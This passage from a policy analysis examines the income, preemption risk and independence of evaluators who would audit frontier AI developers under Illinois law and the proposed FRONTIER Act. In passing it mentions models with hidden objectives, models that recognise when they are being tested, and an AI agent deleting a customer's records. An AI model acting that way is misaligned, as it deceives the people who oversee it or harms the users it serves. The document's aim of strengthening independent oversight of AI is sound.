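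These figures are a poor guide to what an evaluator could earn from frontier audits. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and most of the others sold it alongside consulting, software or other services. AI assurance also includes helping a bank check whether its lending model discriminates, selling software that monitors a hospital's diagnostic system and training staff to follow a standard. Most of this work is for ordinary businesses that use AI, and a law on frontier developers would not require them to buy it.

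The department also measured gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so its figures are not directly comparable with audit fees. As a rough comparison, the whole market in case 3, including the accounting firms' share, would be about $40 million (£30 million) a year in the middle estimate, or about 3% of the department's estimate for the UK alone.

Specialists could win some of the wider market by testing AI systems for banks, insurers and hospitals, which requires partly the same skills. But a team that knows how to look for hidden objectives in an unreleased model may have no particular advantage in checking a bank's lending decisions, and it would compete with hundreds of firms that already do this.

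## Whether the income would last and leave evaluators independent

Estimates of what evaluators could earn assume that the audit requirements take effect and stay in force. Congress could cancel the Illinois requirement before any developer has to comply. Even if the income lasted, it would come from so few companies that many evaluators would depend on one or two of them.

### Legal risks to demand

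According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, the wait until January 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes. It also gives Congress, the courts and the Illinois legislature time to change the law before evaluators earn anything from it.

#### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would create the most work for evaluators, but it could also take away the work they can expect from Illinois. Section 9 of the U.S. House bill would override state law on three subjects, including third-party auditing for catastrophic risks. On those subjects, states could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law among those the bill would displace. Illinois might argue that an obligation already in force isn't new, but developers would be unlikely to hurry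 to buy audits while a court decided.

Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that the July bill narrowed the June draft's preemption in response to critics who found it too broad. The change didn't help auditors, because auditing is still on the shorter list of preempted subjects and the new preemption, unlike the draft's freeze, has no three-year limit.

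Section 9 has no start date either, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal compliance audit would start a year later. Illinois's right to reject a weaker federal audit would be worth little in the meantime, since the state couldn't enforce its own. The delay depends on when the bill becomes law:

| FRONTIER Act becomes law | Next Illinois audit, now cancelled | Federal audit contract due by | Delay |
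|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | January 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 2 months |
| 1 October 2027 | January 2028 | 1 October 2028 | 9 months |
| 31 December 2027 | January 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 12 months |
| 1 July 2028 | January 2029 | 1 July 2029 | 6 months |

The worst time for evaluators would be the end of 2027, when they had already hired staff for the first Illinois audits.

#### An evaluator that hires in 2027

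Suppose an evaluator hires eight people on 1 July 2027 to prepare for audits in Illinois. Together they cost $300,000 a month, or $450,000 a year each, which is close to AVERI's budget per person. Suppose also that the new Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as now worded on 1 October 2027, and the first IVO gets its licence a year later. The evaluator then wins contracts for two compliance audits at $1.15 million each.

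| Date | What happens | Spent on the team so far | Earned from required audits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The evaluator hires eight people | $0 | $0 |
| 1 October 2027 | The FRONTIER Act becomes law and the Illinois requirement lapses | $0.9 million | $0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits would have begun | $1.8 million | $0 |
| 1 October 2028 | Large developers must have hired compliance auditors | $4.5 million | $0 |
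| 1 October 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO | $8.1 million | $2.3 million |

By October 2029 the evaluator is $5.8 million short, slightly more than METR's reported net assets. Preemption causes only part of the shortfall. Two audits would occupy the team for about 20 weeks, so it would need other work to cover its costs even without preemption. Developers might hire auditors before the deadline, as several have promised to do this year.

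The evaluator could reduce the risk by making job offers conditional on a developer signing a contract. It could also ask Larkfield to agree to a cancellation fee that would be due if Congress removed the requirement. But the simplest solution is for Congress to let states enforce their audit requirements until the federal ones begin.

#### Lawsuits, repeal and lack of staff

Even a failed lawsuit could interrupt the income. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has sued several states over internet laws. It objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", saying it could endanger trade secrets and private records (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If a judge paused the Illinois requirement for a year and then upheld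 it, evaluators would still lose that year's fees.

The federal bill also doesn't make its preemption of state audits depend on the federal audits surviving in court. A court could therefore strike down the federal audits in sections 4 and 5 but leave the preemption in section 9 in force, and developers would not have to be audited at all. One added sentence could prevent this by ending the preemption if a court blocked the federal audits.

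Legislators can also repeal a requirement, and officials can suspend one, as the defence department did with its cybersecurity certificates four months before the deadline. Or the government may lack the staff to run the scheme. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it. The July bill provides no money for licensing IVOs, and the adequacy assessments can't become compulsory until somebody issues a licence.

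#### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so any change could only remove developers from the list. If they exempted two of seven very large developers, the middle estimate of the market for assessments would fall from $28 million to $20 million a year. An evaluator that worked only for those two would lose all its assessment income.

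The risk is limited because officials must aim to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, and a new threshold can't take effect until at least 180 days after they publish the final rule. Evaluators would have about six months to find other clients. If officials left the thresholds alone, the list would probably grow, because more companies would pass a fixed dollar amount as spending on AI rose.

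### Too few clients

An evaluator that gets half its income from Larkfield would find it hard to criticise Larkfield, because it could lose that income. One protection is a cap on the share of revenue that may come from any single client. If the cap is c, the evaluator needs at least 1/c clients, rounded up. A 15% cap requires seven clients, because six at 15% each would provide only 90% of its income.

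There may be only about seven covered developers in total. If each hires one auditor and the auditors have no other income, the number of evaluators that can comply is the number of developers divided by the minimum number of clients, rounded down:

| Cap on one client's share | Clients needed | Evaluators, if 5 developers | Evaluators, if 7 developers | Evaluators, if 11 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
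| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One third | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Half | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At 15%, one evaluator would have to audit all seven developers, leaving no competitors and nobody to replace it. The table is somewhat pessimistic, because a very large developer could hire different organisations for its compliance audit and its adequacy assessments, and specialists could subcontract for several of those organisations.

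Brundage and colleagues say that audit firms should avoid depending materially on any one client. They report that other fields usually cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but they don't propose a number for frontier AI. They suggest that the cap may need to be higher there because there are so few frontier companies. They add that a firm could stay below the cap more easily if it also worked for other AI companies or did work besides auditing.

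An evaluator would need a lot of that other work. If Larkfield and another developer each paid it $3 million a year, it would need total revenue of at least $20 million to meet a 15% cap, with $14 million from elsewhere. To meet a 30% cap, it would need at least $10 million, with $4 million from elsewhere.

A low cap would also favour the largest firms. Larkfield's $3 million would be about 0.004% of Deloitte's revenue, so Deloitte would meet the cap automatically, even if the partner in charge of the audit had no other important client. A cap should therefore come with a rule against tying that partner's pay to keeping Larkfield's business.

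The FRONTIER Act doesn't cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer. A reasonable cap might start at 40% and fall to 25% after three years, if enough developers and auditors existed by then. It should count income by the company being audited, even when the money is paid through a lead auditor. Otherwise a subcontractor could earn all its income from audits of Larkfield and still report three lead auditors as separate clients.

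### Competition for the work

Specialists would have to compete with accounting firms, law firms and security testing companies, all of which Brundage and colleagues list as possible auditors. Accounting firms have the advantage for compliance audits because many developers are already their clients and they can wait longer for a contract.

Audit firms can also charge less than the work costs. At AVERI's costs, a compliance audit that needs 80 person-weeks would cost roughly $1 million, with about $808,000 for staff and $190,000 for computing and security. A firm that bid $700,000 would have to accept a $300,000 loss or cut about 30 person-weeks. A large firm might accept the loss for a few years to establish itself, but a small evaluator would have to cut the work. A minimum list of tests would make cutting harder, but it wouldn't stop a rich firm from bidding below cost.

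Developers may also do more of the work together. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating an industry standards body. Such a body could hire evaluators, but an evaluator that had sold tests to all three companies would then have one powerful customer instead of three. If developers owned or controlled the body, Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer would probably stop it from signing audits there, but it could still influence which tests auditors considered normal.

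#### AI as an auditor

AI could take over much of the labour that audit fees now pay for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and investigators have already used AI agents to read most of the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose AI reduced a compliance audit from 80 person-weeks to 20 and raised the computing bill from $100,000 to $400,000:

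| | Mostly people | Mostly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour at $12,000 a week | $960,000 | $240,000 |
| Computing | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Security | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Price | $1.15 million | $730,000 |

The price of an audit would fall by about a third, but the money for staff would fall by three quarters. Much of what wasn't spent on staff might go to AI developers, perhaps including the one under audit. An auditor that used Larkfield's model to examine Larkfield would also be trusting the system it was supposed to check. It would be safer to use models from two other developers and have people check a random sample of the results.

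Automation could also make income steadier by letting evaluators sell continuous monitoring between audits for a fixed monthly fee. A mandate protects some of their work, because even if Larkfield ran the same automated checks itself, it would still need an outsider to sign the report.

### Nonprofits that refuse developers' money

METR's present funding policy rules out audit fees from developers. METR could argue, with some justification, that a compulsory fee differs from a donation because Larkfield has to pay some auditor. But Larkfield would still choose which one, so METR would have a reason to keep Larkfield happy.

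METR could reasonably accept the fees if:

- someone other than the developer assigned the work, or the contract had a fixed term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew
- the amount came from a published scale and passed through an independent fund
- METR published the contract and its total income from each developer, including the value of free model use
- it could afford to lose the client

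Whether METR would meet the last condition depends on what it sells. If it added one $1.15 million compliance audit to its reported revenue of $13.6 million, the client would supply about 8% of the new total, under even a 10% cap. If it instead added a year of adequacy assessments at $4 million, the client would supply about 23%. METR is best suited to the assessments, so it would need a higher cap, more revenue from other sources, or a share of the work as a subcontractor.

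If donors withdrew grants as the fees arrived, METR would have no more money than before and would depend on developers for more of it. Donors could instead promise to keep their grants at the same level for a few years.

A nonprofit could also check the auditors instead of selling audits itself. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. METR could do this analysis with donors' money alone, and its refusal to take developers' money would be an advantage.

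### Other sources of income

#### Insurers

Insurers are attractive customers because they lose money if a test misses a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues call them natural payers for audits, but the market is still young. Some insurers have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance with audits of AI agents, raised $15 million in 2025.

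An insurer that collected $50 million in premiums and spent 5% of that on testing would pay evaluators $2.5 million, slightly more than the middle estimate of what specialists would earn from Illinois. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary operating risks, such as a company's AI agent deleting a customer's records. Insurers have no past catastrophes to use in pricing the risk that a frontier model helps shut down hundreds of hospitals. So evaluators could earn money from insurers without doing much of the work that frontier audits need.

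#### Procurement rules

Governments can also refuse to buy AI that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they specify the assurance level, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor needs, particularly for health and defence. Government contracts can be large. In July 2025, the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $1.15 million audit would cost less than 0.6% of a $200 million contract.

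Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to set rules for AI their own governments buy. If Congress overrode the Illinois audit requirement, the state could require a similar audit of developers that sell to its agencies. A developer with no government customers could ignore such a rule, and officials could drop it when they needed a product quickly.

#### Government contracts and donations

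Some governments pay evaluators directly. In 2025, the European Commission put out contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Government contracts make an evaluator less dependent on developers but expose it to budget cuts and political pressure.

Philanthropy remains more important for several nonprofits. The Audacious Project, which collects money from large donors, provided about $17 million for METR in 2024. That is about seven times the middle estimate of what all specialists together would earn from a year of Illinois audits. Grants can pay for research that no client would buy, such as new ways to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. But grants end, and donors can change their priorities with little warning.

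#### Ordinary companies

There are far more banks, hospitals and retailers than frontier developers, so no single one would have to provide much of an evaluator's income. But work for them could draw testers away from frontier models.

An evaluator with $10 million a year could combine these sources as follows:

| Source | Clients or donors | Amount from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 2 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
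| Insurers and ordinary companies | 8 | $500,000 | $4 million |
| Government contract | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Donors | 2 | $1 million | $2 million |

This evaluator would comply with a 15% cap. If Congress cancelled the audit requirement for a year, the evaluator would lose 30% of its income, which would hurt but probably wouldn't force it to close. An evaluator paid only by the two developers would lose all its income.

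### An interest in more audits

Evaluators that depend on income from mandatory audits have a reason to campaign for more of them. They might exaggerate risks, ask for reports every three months instead of every six, or resist cheaper audit methods.

Organisations that could benefit from mandatory audits are already taking part in the debate about them. Besides METR and Apollo Research, the contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues include staff of Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing company UL Solutions. Legislators should know that some of the people who recommend audits may later sell them, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the paper says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

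Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could also create work for themselves by reporting more often than the minimum. If every IVO chose a third assessment, the seven very large developers in the middle estimate would pay $14 million more a year. An IVO could want the extra report both because it believed the report was necessary and because it would be paid for it.

Defenders of a mandate can reply that developers have a much bigger interest in fewer audits and far more money to lobby for them. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly ten times what the middle estimate suggests specialists would earn each year from Illinois. Legislators also need technical advice, and many of the people who can give it work for evaluators or developers. If everyone with a financial interest stayed silent, officials would know less about which tests work.

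The reply is mostly convincing, because developers will notice and complain about unnecessary audits, but the public can't easily see that an auditor was too lenient. An auditor that wants to keep Larkfield's business also has a reason not to demand extra reports. Leniency towards clients is probably the greater danger. Evaluators should still disclose their audit income when they advise legislators, and should not control the body that sets the rules. Brundage and colleagues want people from outside both the AI and auditing industries to have significant representation on the board of their proposed "auditor of auditors".

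#### The yearly report on the market

The Government Accountability Office's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would cover the number, capacity and independence of IVOs and the barriers to entry. It would also have to recommend legal or administrative changes to help protect that independence.

The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before anyone had a licence. It would cover only IVOs, so Congress might learn little about compliance auditors, who need no licence and would start work earlier.

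The office could measure more than the bill lists. The most useful figure would be the share of each IVO's revenue that comes from its largest client, which the office could probably calculate from the funding reports that licensing rules must require. It could also count how often developers replace an IVO after a critical report, and how many IVOs rely on the same subcontractors.

None of the listed items directly covers assessment quality. Brundage and colleagues suggest testing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and checking whether reports contain enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work. They also want public reports on the state of auditing at least every three months. A yearly report could miss an evaluator that lost its main client and closed between reports.
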